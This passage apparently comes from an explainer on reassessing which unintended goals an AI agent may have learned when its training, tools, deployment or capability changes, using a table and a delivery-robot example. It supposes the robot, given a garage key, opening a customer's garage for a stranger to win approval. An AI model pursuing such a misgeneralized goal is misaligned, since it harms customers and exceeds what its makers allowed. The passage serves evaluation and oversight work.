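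Other changes affect different parts of the ranking, so investigators may not have to redo the whole ranking. The next table is based on reasoning about the criteria, not on experiments.

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| further training | the probability of each candidate, including those the agent passed |
| new tools or permissions | the harm, and how often the candidate and the goal now call for different actions |
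| a new deployment setting | how often they call for different actions, and whether the old tests are still realistic |
| a more capable model in the same role | everything |

Suppose the robot's makers give it a key to customers' garages. Its training hasn't changed, so it is no more likely to pursue green doors than before. But a robot that seeks bystanders' approval might now open a garage for a stranger, so approval could move to the top of the list. If the makers instead send the robot to a city where every building has one shared entrance, the colour of the door will rarely matter. They would also have to reconsider any candidates they had merged because those goals predicted the same behaviour in the old setting. For example, "leave the parcel in the same corner" and "leave the parcel by the gate" may have led the robot to the same spot in the suburbs, but they wouldn't in an apartment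 lobby.
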